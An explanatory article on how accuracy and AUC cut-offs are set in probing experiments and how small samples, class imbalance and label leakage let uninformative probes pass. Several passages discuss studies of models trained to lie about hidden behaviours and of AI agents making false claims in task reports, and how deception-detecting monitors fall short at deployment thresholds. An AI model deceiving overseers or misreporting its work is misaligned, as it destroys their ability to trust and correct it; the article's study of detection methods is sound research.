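# Accuracy and AUC cut-offs in probing experiments: how they are set and when they pass false signals

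## How a probing experiment reaches its verdict

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to find out whether they contain information about some property of the input or of the network's behaviour. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the truth of a statement, or whether a reply is a lie. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear form of the method on image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout the network. A probe's score is a number, but a probing experiment usually has to end in a yes or a no. Many researchers therefore set a cut-off, say 65% correct labels on examples outside the probe's training data, and declare the property found if the probe reaches it.

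Some of these verdicts bear on AI safety. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) distinguish two hopes for lie-detecting probes. Under the weak hope, a lie detector is one auditing tool among many, and a moderate signal is enough. Under the strong hope, it supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% probability, enough for a developer to base a safety argument on. If a probe passed its cut-off by luck, or by detecting something other than lying, that argument would rely on a check that had not really been made. After testing four detectors, Cooney and colleagues judge the strong hope well out of reach for current methods and the weak one still plausible.

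### From labelled texts to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vectors from the layer below to compute a new vector for each token. These vectors are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activation vectors has 4,096 numbers.

A linear probe at one layer multiplies each number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

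$$s = w \cdot a + b$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ the constant and $s$ the score. A higher score means the example looks more like the positive class. Training finds a $w$ and a $b$ that give positive examples high scores and negative examples low ones.

The probe is kept simple because a more flexible classifier may work the property out for itself, and its success would then reflect the classifier more than the network. Not all researchers agree. Belinkov's critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), also describes the opposite argument, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. Linear probes remain the usual choice for testing whether a property is easy to read off.

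Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether a model's activations differ when an earlier step of a calculation contains a mistake. They generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and gave the model two copies of each, with an answer to the first step already in the conversation. That answer was right in the clean copy, labelled 0, and wrong in the corrupted copy, labelled 1. The wrong answers were, for example, off by one or ten times too large.

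They ran the texts through the frozen model and stored the activations at every layer. A 200-token text produces 200 vectors per layer, but the probe takes only one, so they tried both the last token's vector and the average over all tokens. For each option at each layer, they fitted a separate probe by logistic regression, which converts the probe's score into a probability of label 1. They then measured each probe's AUC on texts outside its training data and picked the layer with the highest value. AUC, defined below, measures how well a probe ranks texts, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect.

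In all five models, the best layer's AUC exceeded 0.98. Before the first layer, the AUC for the last token was exactly 0.5, because the vector at that point depends only on the last token, which is the same in both copies. If Goel and colleagues had set a cut-off of 0.70 in advance, every model would have passed.

Researchers train a probe on each layer because they don't know beforehand where a property will be easiest to read. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of deception probes was near 50% in early layers, peaked in the middle layers and fell slightly towards the end. Alain and Bengio found that probe error in an image classifier instead fell almost continuously, from 99% at the input to 31% near the output.

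Cross-validation is a routine step in getting from activations to a usable score. The experimenter splits the examples into K parts, called folds, trains the probe on all but one fold, and tests it on the one left out. The experimenter repeats this until every fold has been the test set, so every example gets a score from a probe that did not train on it.

The ridge penalty (also called L2 regularisation) adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training objective. With thousands of weights and a few dozen examples, infinitely many choices of $w$ fit the training labels perfectly, and the penalty selects one with small weights. A larger λ gives smaller weights.

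Papers choose the penalty strength λ in different ways. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, fixed it at 10 because an earlier deception study had done so. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes a search over four penalty strengths with three-fold cross-validation.

### Accuracy and AUC on six examples

Suppose a probe for lying has scored six replies, three of which are lies. The experimenter has chosen to classify a reply as a lie if its score is above 0.5.

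| Reply | Truth | Score | Label at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lie | 0.9 | lie |
| B | lie | 0.7 | lie |
| C | honest | 0.6 | lie (wrong) |
| D | lie | 0.4 | honest (wrong) |
| E | honest | 0.3 | honest |
| F | honest | 0.2 | honest |

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly, here 4 of 6, or 0.67.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the 0.5 line. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Three lies and three honest replies make nine pairs. Lies A and B each outscore all three honest replies, and lie D outscores E and F but not C. The lie therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and many papers write AUROC. The curve plots the share of lies caught against the share of honest replies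 wrongly flagged as the line moves from the top score to the bottom. The area under it equals the pairwise probability.

Moving the cut-off changes the accuracy but not the AUC, which stays at 0.89. At 0.35, the probe classifies reply D correctly and accuracy rises to 5/6. At 0.1, it labels everything a lie and accuracy drops to one half. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUC because no single cut-off is comparable between different kinds of probe, or between a probe's training data and other kinds of data. However, a high AUC doesn't show whether anyone can find a good cut-off.

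### The cut-off and the decision threshold

The line at 0.5 in the table is a decision threshold, the score above which a single example counts as positive. A cut-off is the accuracy or AUC that the probe must reach over all the test examples for the experimenter to declare the property found. The two are easy to confuse because each is a number that a score has to reach.

A deployed monitor uses a decision threshold to determine when to act. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests that would help a cyber-attack. When a prompt's score exceeds a threshold τ, the system can intervene instead of letting the model continue. They chose τ on a separate set of examples to minimise a weighted mix of false alarms and misses, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic.

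A probe can pass almost any AUC cut-off and still do badly at the threshold its users need. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for false claims in the reports of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. The probe had an AUC of 0.979, but at a threshold that raised a false alarm on 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 runs with false claims. It caught 21 at a 2% false-alarm rate and all 37 at 5%. These shares are rough because there were only 37 positive runs, but the differences are too large for the small sample to explain.

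The choice of measure can also change the verdict. Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie about hidden behaviours, then tested several detectors on them, including two probes. One probe used a design from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and they fitted the other to the model's answer when asked "did you lie?". Both had a median AUC of 0.75. The researchers set each threshold so that about 1% of ordinary replies would trigger it. At those thresholds, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies labelled correctly and the share of honest replies labelled correctly) was 0.52 for the Apollo probe, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and 0.65 for the did-you-lie probe. An AUC cut-off of 0.70 would therefore pass both probes, while a balanced-accuracy cut-off of 0.65 would fail the Apollo probe and barely pass the other.

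### What a pass could mean

Belinkov imagines a probing result of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, and compared with what. The answer depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. Researchers and their readers move between three claims, often without saying so.

A modest claim is that the probe's score is above chance, meaning that the same procedure would rarely score so high if the activations carried no information about the labels. How rarely depends mostly on the number of examples, since small test sets are more likely to produce high scores by luck.

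A probing experiment has to show that the trained network adds something beyond its input, because activations are computed from a text and the text may give the label away. In one set of replies from a Llama model in *The Geometry of Lies (2026)*, 125 of the 139 lies were false denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, gives an AUC of 0.916. A probe with an AUC of 0.90 on this set would clear most cut-offs but do worse than that check.

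A probe sometimes outperforms a classifier that uses only word frequencies. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a probe on a one-billion-parameter model scored 0.999 on one dataset, 0.442 higher than such a classifier. Vocabulary alone therefore doesn't explain the probe's score, but other information a reader could get from the text might.

The system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, can also reveal the label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions either as a normal assistant or in a role such as a flat-earther. On the Llama model they tested, the did-you-lie probe had an AUC of 0.901 and a probe built from simple true and false statements had 0.899. But in this data every false answer had a role in its system prompt, and no true answer did. When they gave both kinds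 of answer the same role prompt, the statement-based probe still had an AUC of 0.885, while the did-you-lie probe fell to 0.328, which means it ranked most pairs of true and false answers in the wrong order. No cut-off on the original AUCs could have shown which probe would fail this test. Comparing a probe with the raw text doesn't show whether training produced the signal either, because even a network with random weights can make a label easier to read.

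The claim that *the network uses the property* is usually the one people care about, but a probe's score supports it least, because the probe plays no part in producing the network's output. Goel and colleagues' probe detected a planted mistake from activations almost perfectly, yet its score was close to useless for predicting whether that mistake would make the final answer wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the agents that made the false claims ran on Gemini models, but the probe read activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, a different model through which the researchers had replayed the transcripts. The probe therefore wasn't detecting the internal state of the models that made the claims.

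To test whether a network uses the information a probe detects, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations while the network runs. *Detection Without Correction (2026)* reports that steering failed to correct false answers in all seven models tested. This is evidence that the models don't use the information, but it isn't decisive, because the steering may have been applied at the wrong layer. Bajwa and Poesio found that the layer where steering works best can be well before the layer where detection works best.

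### An invented experiment

The calculations from here on need a fixed example. The following one is invented, though its network has the same dimensions as Llama-3.1-8B.

A researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish deceptive replies from honest ones. The model has 32 layers, and each activation vector has 4,096 numbers. She has labelled examples from 12 scenarios. A scenario is one dataset or type of situation, such as a negotiation or a report on a task that went wrong. Each scenario has 40 examples, 20 deceptive and 20 honest.

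For every scenario and every layer, she fits a linear probe with a ridge penalty and scores it by 5-fold cross-validation. Each fit trains on 32 examples and tests on the remaining 8. The probe has 128 times as many weights as training examples. Her cut-offs are 0.65 for accuracy and 0.70 for AUC. On 40 held-out examples, an accuracy of 0.65 means 26 correct labels. If all 40 scores go into a single ranking, an AUC of 0.70 means the deceptive example scores higher than the non-deceptive one in 280 of the 400 pairs.

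Forty examples is a small but realistic test set. Bajwa and Poesio used two deception test sets. The first has only 54 examples, 27 of each kind, so they added a second with 742.

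## What accuracy and AUC chance alone produces

On the six scored replies above, the probe had an accuracy of 0.67 and an AUC of 0.89, but a probe with no information about lying could do as well. If it labelled each reply by coin toss, it would get at least four of the six right 34% of the time. Three lies and three honest replies can be ordered by score in 20 ways, and two of those orders give an AUC of 8/9 (0.89) or more, so a random ranking would reach that AUC 10% of the time.

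An experimenter who sets a cut-off needs the same calculation for her own sample size. A procedure's null distribution is the set of results it can give when there is no signal, with the probability of each. Accuracy and AUC each have a simple null distribution if the experimenter fixes the probe and its decision threshold before she looks at the test examples, and if those examples are independent of each other.

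Cross-validation breaks the first condition because each example helps train the probes that score the others. The spread is then wider than the simple formulas give. Teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) therefore recommend the coin-toss calculation only when there is no cross-validation, and otherwise a permutation test, which reruns the analysis on shuffled labels. The numbers below are for a simpler version of the invented experiment, in which the researcher trains one probe on other data and tests it on 40 new replies, 20 deceptive and 20 honest.

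### Accuracy

Suppose the activations carry no information about deception and half of all replies are deceptive. Each label the probe assigns is then right with probability 1/2. The probability of at least $k$ correct labels out of $n$ is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

If a probe's predictions on $n$ two-class examples are no better than coin tosses, the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution, and the expected accuracy is 0.5. Each prediction has variance 0.25, so the accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, which is 0.079 for 40 examples.

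The researcher's accuracy cut-off of 0.65 is 26 correct labels out of 40, which is 1.9 standard deviations above chance. Summing the formula from 26 to 40 gives 0.040, so about one uninformative probe in 25 passes. With 200 examples, the standard deviation of accuracy falls to 0.035 and the same cut-off requires at least 130 correct labels, which an uninformative probe reaches about once in 75,000 attempts.

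The 4.0% is an upper limit. The binomial is exact if the label of each test reply is a coin toss, but the researcher has exactly 20 replies of each kind. A probe that calls every reply deceptive therefore always gets 20 right and can never pass. The standard deviation of accuracy is 0.072 for a probe that calls 30% of replies deceptive, and it reaches the binomial's 0.079 only for a probe that calls half of them deceptive.

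Dependence between examples has a larger effect in the opposite direction, making it more likely that a probe passes by chance. In an extreme case, the 40 replies are ten different replies, each copied four times. A probe at chance then makes only ten independent guesses. It needs seven correct to reach 0.65, which happens 17% of the time. Paraphrases of one prompt, or several replies from one conversation, fall somewhere between this case and 40 independent examples.

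### AUC

In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil show that the Wilcoxon test, a much older rank test, estimates the same pairwise probability as the AUC, which makes the AUC easy to analyse. In its Mann–Whitney form, the test counts the pairs in which the positive example scores higher than the negative one.

To get that count, rank all $n$ test examples by score, with rank 1 for the lowest, and add up the ranks of the $n_+$ positives. Call the sum $R$. The number of pairs that the positives win is

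$$U = R - \frac{n_+(n_+ + 1)}{2}$$

and dividing $U$ by the total number of pairs, $n_+ n_-$, gives the AUC. In the six-reply example, the lies have ranks 6, 5 and 3. Their sum is 14, and subtracting 6 leaves the eight winning pairs found earlier.

If the scores carry no information, the positives' ranks are a random draw from the numbers 1 to $n$, without replacement. One such rank has variance $(n^2-1)/12$. Drawing $n_+$ of them without replacement multiplies this by $n_+ n_-/(n-1)$, so the variance of $U$ is $n_+ n_-(n+1)/12$. Dividing by $(n_+ n_-)^2$ gives

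$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{AUC}) = \frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}$$

The formula depends only on the two class sizes. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) notes that the distribution of the data doesn't matter, so the result holds for bell-shaped, skewed or any other scores without ties. Researchers in other fields use the same variance. *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020), for example, uses it to pick out informative features in mass spectrometry. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) starts from it to decide when a probe for demographic bias in a language model has detected anything.

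With 20 deceptive and 20 honest replies, the AUC of an uninformative probe has a variance of 41/4,800 and a standard deviation of 0.092. An AUC of 0.70 is 2.16 standard deviations above 0.5, and an uninformative probe reaches it about 1.5% of the time. With 100 replies of each kind, the standard deviation is 0.041 and the probability of reaching 0.70 is below one in a million.

With balanced classes, chance AUCs are about 15% more spread out than chance accuracies from the same number of examples. The 40 labelled replies form 400 pairs for the AUC, but these pairs are not independent, because one deceptive reply with an unusually high score outranks the other reply in all 20 of its pairs. The standard deviation of the AUC is therefore 3.7 times as large as the 0.025 it would be if the pairs were independent.

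"No signal" can mean that the scores of the two classes have the same distribution, or only that the AUC is 0.5. The usual formula for the AUC's standard deviation is exact in the first case. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that textbooks are wrong to describe the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test as a test for identical distributions, because it can only detect an AUC different from 0.5. He simulated two classes of 1,000 examples each, with the same average score but very different spreads. The AUC centred on 0.5, but its standard deviation was 0.0155, while the usual formula gives 0.0129.

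This can matter a good deal with small samples. Suppose the honest replies all score close to zero while the deceptive ones scatter widely on both sides. Each deceptive reply then scores either above all the honest ones or below all of them, and the AUC is the share that score above. The chance that 14 or more of 20 deceptive replies score above is 5.8%, nearly four times the 1.5% calculated earlier. It is debatable whether to call this a false positive, because the scores' distance from zero does contain information about deception, though not the kind that the probe's AUC is supposed to measure.

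### The lowest passing score at each sample size

The p-value of a score is the probability that an uninformative probe would do at least as well. The table gives the lowest accuracy and AUC with p-values below 0.05 and below 0.001, assuming classes of equal size and a probe fixed in advance. The accuracies come from the binomial sum. The AUCs come from the exact distribution of $U$ for 20 examples, and for the other sample sizes from a normal approximation corrected for the slightly thinner tails of $U$. They are rounded up to three decimals where necessary.

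| Test examples | Accuracy, p < 0.05 | Accuracy, p < 0.001 | AUC, p < 0.05 | AUC, p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 0.775 | 0.655 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.596 | 0.678 |
| 200 | 0.565 | 0.615 | 0.568 | 0.626 |
| 1,000 | 0.527 | 0.55 | 0.531 | 0.557 |

The researcher's accuracy cut-off of 0.65 is the lowest that is significant at the 0.05 level with 40 examples. With 20 examples, the same cut-off would pass 13% of uninformative probes, and an AUC cut-off of 0.70 would pass 7%. Bajwa and Poesio's smaller deception test set has 27 examples of each kind, and an uninformative probe would reach an AUC of 0.70 on it about one time in 200. A cut-off copied from one paper to another therefore passes a different share of uninformative probes unless the test sets are of similar size.

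In the bottom row, an accuracy of 0.53 on 1,000 examples is unlikely to be luck, but the probe gets only three more labels right per hundred than coin flips would. A low p-value is evidence of some signal, but with a large enough test set, even a very weak signal produces one. These probabilities are also for a single test, whereas the invented experiment has 384, one for each of the 32 layers in each of the 12 scenarios.

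### Seventy per cent accuracy from noise

Neuroscientists met this problem before people probed language models. They train classifiers on brain recordings to predict, for example, which of two movements a person is about to make, often with only a few dozen trials. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, list fifteen studies that failed to account for sample size when judging whether a classifier had succeeded. Many compared their accuracies with the theoretical 50% for two classes, but random guessing is only certain to score 50% with unlimited data.

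To measure how high accuracy can get by chance, one study ran three common types of classifier, with 10-fold cross-validation, on 100 data sets of random noise split arbitrarily into classes. The number of examples varied from 24 to 500. With fewer than 100 examples, some two-class accuracies reached 70% or more, and some four-class accuracies reached 50%, twice the theoretical chance level of 25%. Results were similar for all three classifiers.

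These results are about what the binomial distribution predicts, even though they look alarming. With 24 examples, 17 correct labels give an accuracy of 71%, and random guessing gets 17 or more right 3.2% of the time. Among 100 noise data sets of that size, about three should reach that accuracy. The problem is less with the classifiers than with reading a single accuracy of 70% without knowing the sample size.

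Combrisson and Jerbi also tried to fix the problem by changing the cross-validation. Five folds gave about the same spread as ten. Leaving out one example at a time increased the spread. Repeating the whole procedure up to 20 times with new splits barely reduced it, which makes sense because splitting the same 40 examples again adds no data.

Computer-generated random noise might behave differently from real recordings, so the researchers repeated the exercise on brain activity recorded before participants saw a stimulus. They used magnetic recordings from four people and recordings from electrodes implanted in four epilepsy patients. Each stretch of the patients' recordings was labeled with an event that had not happened yet, so there should have been nothing to decode. Small samples again gave accuracies far from 50%.

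They propose replacing the theoretical chance level with a significance threshold that depends on sample size. Their table uses the same binomial calculation as the one above, but it lists the score a result must exceed instead of the lowest passing score. For 40 examples, two classes and p < 0.05, they give 62.5%, or 25 correct labels, so the lowest passing score is 26, or 65%. They also computed thresholds from 10,000 random shuffles of the labels, which were close to the binomial ones and slightly stricter for small samples. They caution that this agreement may not hold for other data, because cross-validated predictions are not independent, and they suggest comparing the two methods on at least part of any new data set.

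### When one class is rare

Lies and other kinds of misbehaviour are often much rarer than ordinary replies, so a probe can have high accuracy without detecting any of them. If 90% of the examples are negative, a probe that gives every example the same score and labels them all negative has an accuracy of 0.90. Its AUC is 0.5, because every positive example ties with every negative one.

The always-no probe is the extreme case of something more general. Let $\pi$ be the share of examples that are positive and $q$ the share that the probe labels positive. If the probe's labels are unrelated to the truth, its expected accuracy is

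$$\pi q + (1-\pi)(1-q)$$

If an uninformative probe labels a fraction $q$ of examples positive, its expected accuracy is 0.5 when the classes are equal, whatever the value of $q$. With 10% positives, its expected accuracy is $0.9 - 0.8q$, which is above a 0.65 cut-off whenever the probe labels fewer than 31% of examples positive. More data makes such a probe more likely to pass, because its accuracy gets closer to that expected value.

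Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the shares labelled correctly in each class. An uninformative probe correctly labels, on average, a share $q$ of the positives and $1-q$ of the negatives, so its expected balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any mix of classes. For example, the always-no probe correctly labels none of the positives and all of the negatives, which averages to 0.5.

Balanced accuracy corrects the average chance score but not the spread around it. If only 4 of the researcher's 40 replies were deceptive, each deceptive reply would account for 0.125 of balanced accuracy. A probe that labels half of all replies deceptive at random would then reach a balanced accuracy of 0.65 about 14% of the time, compared with 4.0% when the classes are equal.

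The AUC has the same weakness. With 4 positives and 36 negatives, the null variance is 41/1,728 and the standard deviation is 0.154, up from 0.092 with 20 of each. A probe that finds no signal will then reach an AUC of 0.70 by chance about one time in ten. The total is still 40 examples, so a reader who sees only the total can't tell that the false-positive risk has risen.

Adding negatives is usually easy but hardly helps. As their number grows, the variance approaches $1/(12 n_+)$, which depends only on the number of positives. With four positives and an unlimited supply of negatives, the AUC would still reach 0.70 by chance 8.6% of the time. With ten positives and 30 negatives, again 40 examples in all, that falls to about 3%. The size of the smaller class is therefore the first number to check when judging whether an AUC could be luck.

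### Requiring both cut-offs

In the invented experiment, the researcher claims to have found deception only if the probe reaches both 0.65 accuracy and 0.70 AUC. By chance alone, a probe would reach the accuracy cut-off 4.0% of the time and the AUC cut-off 1.5% of the time. If the two scores were independent, it would reach both only 0.06% of the time, and requiring both would be a very strict test.

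Accuracy and AUC are far from independent, since both come from the same 40 scores. If chance ranks most deceptive replies near the top, the AUC rises and most of those replies also fall on the right side of any sensible decision threshold. When the threshold is at the middle of the scores, the correlation between accuracy and AUC under the null is about 0.86.

Probes that reach both cut-offs are a subset of those that reach the AUC cut-off, so the joint rate can't exceed 1.5%. A normal approximation with the correlation above gives a joint rate a little over 1%, nearly twenty times the product of the two separate rates. Requiring 0.65 accuracy therefore removes only about a quarter of the probes that reach an AUC of 0.70 by chance.

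An accuracy cut-off of 0.65 and an AUC cut-off of 0.70 require nearly the same strength of signal. Suppose the scores of deceptive and honest replies form two bell curves of equal width, with centres $s$ standard deviations apart. Hai and Li give the AUC as $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best achievable accuracy with classes of equal size is $\Phi(s/2)$. An AUC of 0.70 requires $s = 0.74$, and the best accuracy at that separation is 0.645.

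The accuracy cut-off rejects more probes when the decision threshold is badly placed, because a probe that ranks the replies well can then pass on AUC but fail on accuracy. This happens to probes with a real signal as well as to those that rank well by chance, so requiring both cut-offs rejects some of each. Raising the AUC cut-off is a more direct way to reduce false positives. With 40 balanced examples, raising it from 0.70 to 0.78 cuts the probability of passing by chance from 1.5% to just under 0.1%.

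## How researchers choose the cut-offs

Researchers can use the calculations above to find the false-positive rate of any cut-off, but they still have to choose one. Some reuse a round number from earlier work. Others accept any score that chance would rarely produce, require a set margin over a control, or derive the cut-off from what they need the probe to do.

### Labels for the AUC

The best-known cut-offs for the AUC come from medical statistics. *Applied Logistic Regression*, a textbook by Hosmer, Lemeshow and Sturdivant, calls an AUC from 0.7 to 0.8 "acceptable", from 0.8 to 0.9 "excellent" and 0.9 or above "outstanding". *An Overview of the Assessment of Logistic Regression Models*, by Shang, Robinson and Wulff, reproduces these labels from the textbook's 2013 edition as "general guidelines", with no data or calculation to support the boundaries. In *Evidence of questionable research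 practices in clinical prediction models* (2023), White, Parsons and colleagues conclude that such thresholds have no scientific basis and reflect a preference for round numbers.

The labels also change from paper to paper. *Prognostic models for complete recovery in ischemic stroke* credits Hosmer and Lemeshow too, but calls the same three bands fair, good and excellent. White and colleagues quote one published scale on which an AUC of 0.65 is "poor" and another on which it is "acceptable". They also cite a review of the labels used in 58 papers, which recommended reporting AUCs without labels.

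What counts as a high AUC depends on the task. *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)* proposes a scale for how well knowing a patient's hospital predicts death after a heart attack. On that scale, which is based on its authors' experience, an AUC above 0.72 means a "very large" difference between hospitals. In probing, high AUCs can be easy to reach because researchers often write the positive and negative examples themselves and can make them easy to tell apart. Goel and colleagues' probes for detecting planted arithmetic mistakes all exceeded 0.98.

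An AUC labelled "good" can still come from a poor study. The systematic review *Diabetic Foot Ulcer Classification Models Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Techniques* found that 51% of the reported AUCs were at least 0.8, but it rated every study as having a high risk of bias.

### Published AUCs just above the round numbers

If a model with an AUC of 0.70 is labelled better than one with 0.69, a researcher whose model scores 0.69 has a reason to keep adjusting it. White and colleagues looked for signs of this among clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. They searched more than 19 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, and extracted 306,888 AUC values from 96,986 of those abstracts. They analysed confidence limits separately, counted the remaining values in bins 0.01 wide, and fitted a smooth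 curve to the counts.

The counts were clearly higher than the curve just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and lower just below, amounting to thousands of unexpected results. They should have followed the curve if researchers and journals treated 0.70 like any other number. Rounding can't explain the pattern, because the analysis excluded AUCs given to only one decimal place. The pattern remained when the analysis included only the highest AUC in each abstract.

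White and colleagues attribute the excesses to "hacking", meaning that researchers re-analyse their data until a model passes, or fit many models and report the best. They list methods such as removing hard-to-fit examples, trying several random seeds, or rounding 0.79 up to 0.8. Some of this may be unintentional. Researchers have similar freedom in probing experiments, where they also choose the layer, the token position and the penalty.

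Selective publication could produce a similar pattern without anybody re-running an analysis. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* reviewed 19 studies of prediction models for a facial pain disorder. Their training-set AUCs all lay between 0.726 and 0.991, and a statistical test suggested that low results were missing. To separate the two explanations, White and colleagues looked at the journal *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results, and found a similar pattern. This is evidence against journals being the main cause, but it doesn't show that authors re-analysed their data, because the same gap would appear if authors never wrote up models that scored 0.69.

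The study also can't be used to identify which individual AUCs are too high, and nobody knows what the distribution would look like without hacking. It covers only abstracts, where authors may report only their best results. Even so, sharp jumps at three round numbers are hard to explain unless those numbers influenced what people reported.

### A cut-off from shuffled labels

A permutation test replaces the round-number cut-off with a comparison to chance. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) used one on 636 short sentences, each scored from −5 to 5 for the state of mind it expresses, from despair to compassion. The probes predicted these scores, and Zhao measured their success by R², the share of the variation in scores that a probe accounts for. The coin-toss formula doesn't apply to R², so the null distribution had to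 come from the data.

Zhao shuffled the labels 200 times and repeated the whole training and testing procedure each time. If $b$ of the 200 shuffles do at least as well as the true labels, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{200+1}$$

With 200 shuffles, a result is significant at the 0.05 level if no more than nine shuffles match it. In Zhao's experiment, none did for any of the five language models, so every p-value was 1/201, or 0.00498, the lowest that 200 shuffles can give. A p-value below 0.001 would require at least 1,000 shuffles.

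This kind of cut-off adjusts to the sample size, the mix of labels and how the researcher splits the data. However, it sets no minimum strength for the result. Zhao's weakest and strongest models had R² values of 0.632 and 0.791 but identical p-values.

A permutation test also has to repeat, for each shuffle, every choice that used the labels. For one model, Zhao picked layer 24 after a preliminary sweep for the layer that best reflected the annotations, but the permutation test covered only the probing at that layer. The omission hardly matters here because the R² of 0.778 is so far above the shuffled results, but it could determine whether a borderline score passes.

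### A margin over a measured control

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) add a minimum strength and measure how large it should be. They test whether the activations of 25 language models separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They mainly use BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 datasets with 2,000 sentences each, arranged in pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump".

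Their probe's weights are the average activation vector of the grammatical training sentences minus that of the ungrammatical ones. In each run, they fit it to 1,600 randomly chosen sentences and measure its accuracy on others. They do 100 runs with the true labels and compare them with equivalent runs in which they shuffle the training labels.

To count as a success, a probe must have an average accuracy at least 5 percentage points higher than that of the shuffled-label probes, and the difference must be significant on Welch's t-test after Holm's correction for multiple tests. Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that both groups have equal spread.

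Li and Kim based the 5-point margin on results from a position in the sentence where probes should find nothing. The example above becomes ungrammatical only at "likes", so the activations at "dogs" shouldn't reveal which sentence is ungrammatical. Probes at this position gave results between −2.62 and +1.65 points, and Li and Kim chose 5 to be conservative. When they fitted probes to example sentences from the linguistics literature and tested them on BLiMP, the probes succeeded on between 13.4% of the datasets, for the smallest model, and 94.0%, for Qwen3-14B.

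This control measures noise well, but little else. The models process text from left to right, so two sentences that are identical up to "dogs" have identical activations at that word. Any superficial difference that starts at the next word, such as a verb ending, is therefore absent from the control. Li and Kim check for other explanations in separate experiments.

They also use the control position twice, first to set the margin above everything they observed there, and then to report that the models show no sensitivity at that position. The second use adds little evidence, because a probe whose result helped set the margin could hardly have exceeded it. They could have avoided the problem by setting the margin on some of the datasets and reporting the control result for the rest.

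The Welch test has a different weakness, because it assumes that the 100 accuracies are independent. When Li and Kim fit and test a probe on the same dataset, two runs share on average 1,280 of their 1,600 training sentences and 80 of their 400 test sentences. If accuracies have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two runs have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average over $n$ runs is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

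The test uses $\sigma^2/n$ as the variance of the mean, which ignores the correlation between runs. With 100 runs and a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error is 4.6 times as large as the test assumes. Adding runs shrinks the test's standard error without limit, even though it adds no new sentences.

When Li and Kim fit on one dataset and test on another, all 100 runs use the same test sentences. The random choice of 2,000 test sentences adds an error with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and the spread between runs includes none of it. A one-point lead could therefore be highly significant even if a new set of sentences would reverse it. Significance here shows that the lead would survive more reruns on the same sentences, which is less than most readers would infer from a p-value.

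The 5-point margin compensates for most of this. On 2,000 independent sentences, 5 points is about 4.5 standard deviations, so an uninformative probe is unlikely to pass by luck. But the smallest non-English dataset they test later has only 280 sentences. With that few, 5 points is 1.7 standard deviations, and an uninformative probe would reach the margin about 5% of the time.

### Working backwards from the use

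If a probe will be used as a monitor, researchers can base its cut-off on the error rates its users will tolerate. Suppose a company wants to catch half of a model's lies and will tolerate false alarms on 1% of honest replies. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, the centres must be 2.33 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.95. Catching 80% of lies would require an AUC of about 0.99. A probe with an "acceptable" AUC of 0.70 would catch about 6% of lies at the same false-alarm rate.

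Real scores don't always follow bell curves. The AUC of Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims implies a catch rate of 71% at 1% false alarms under this calculation, but the actual rate was 19%. If the use requires a particular catch rate, setting the cut-off on that rate is safer than setting it on the AUC.

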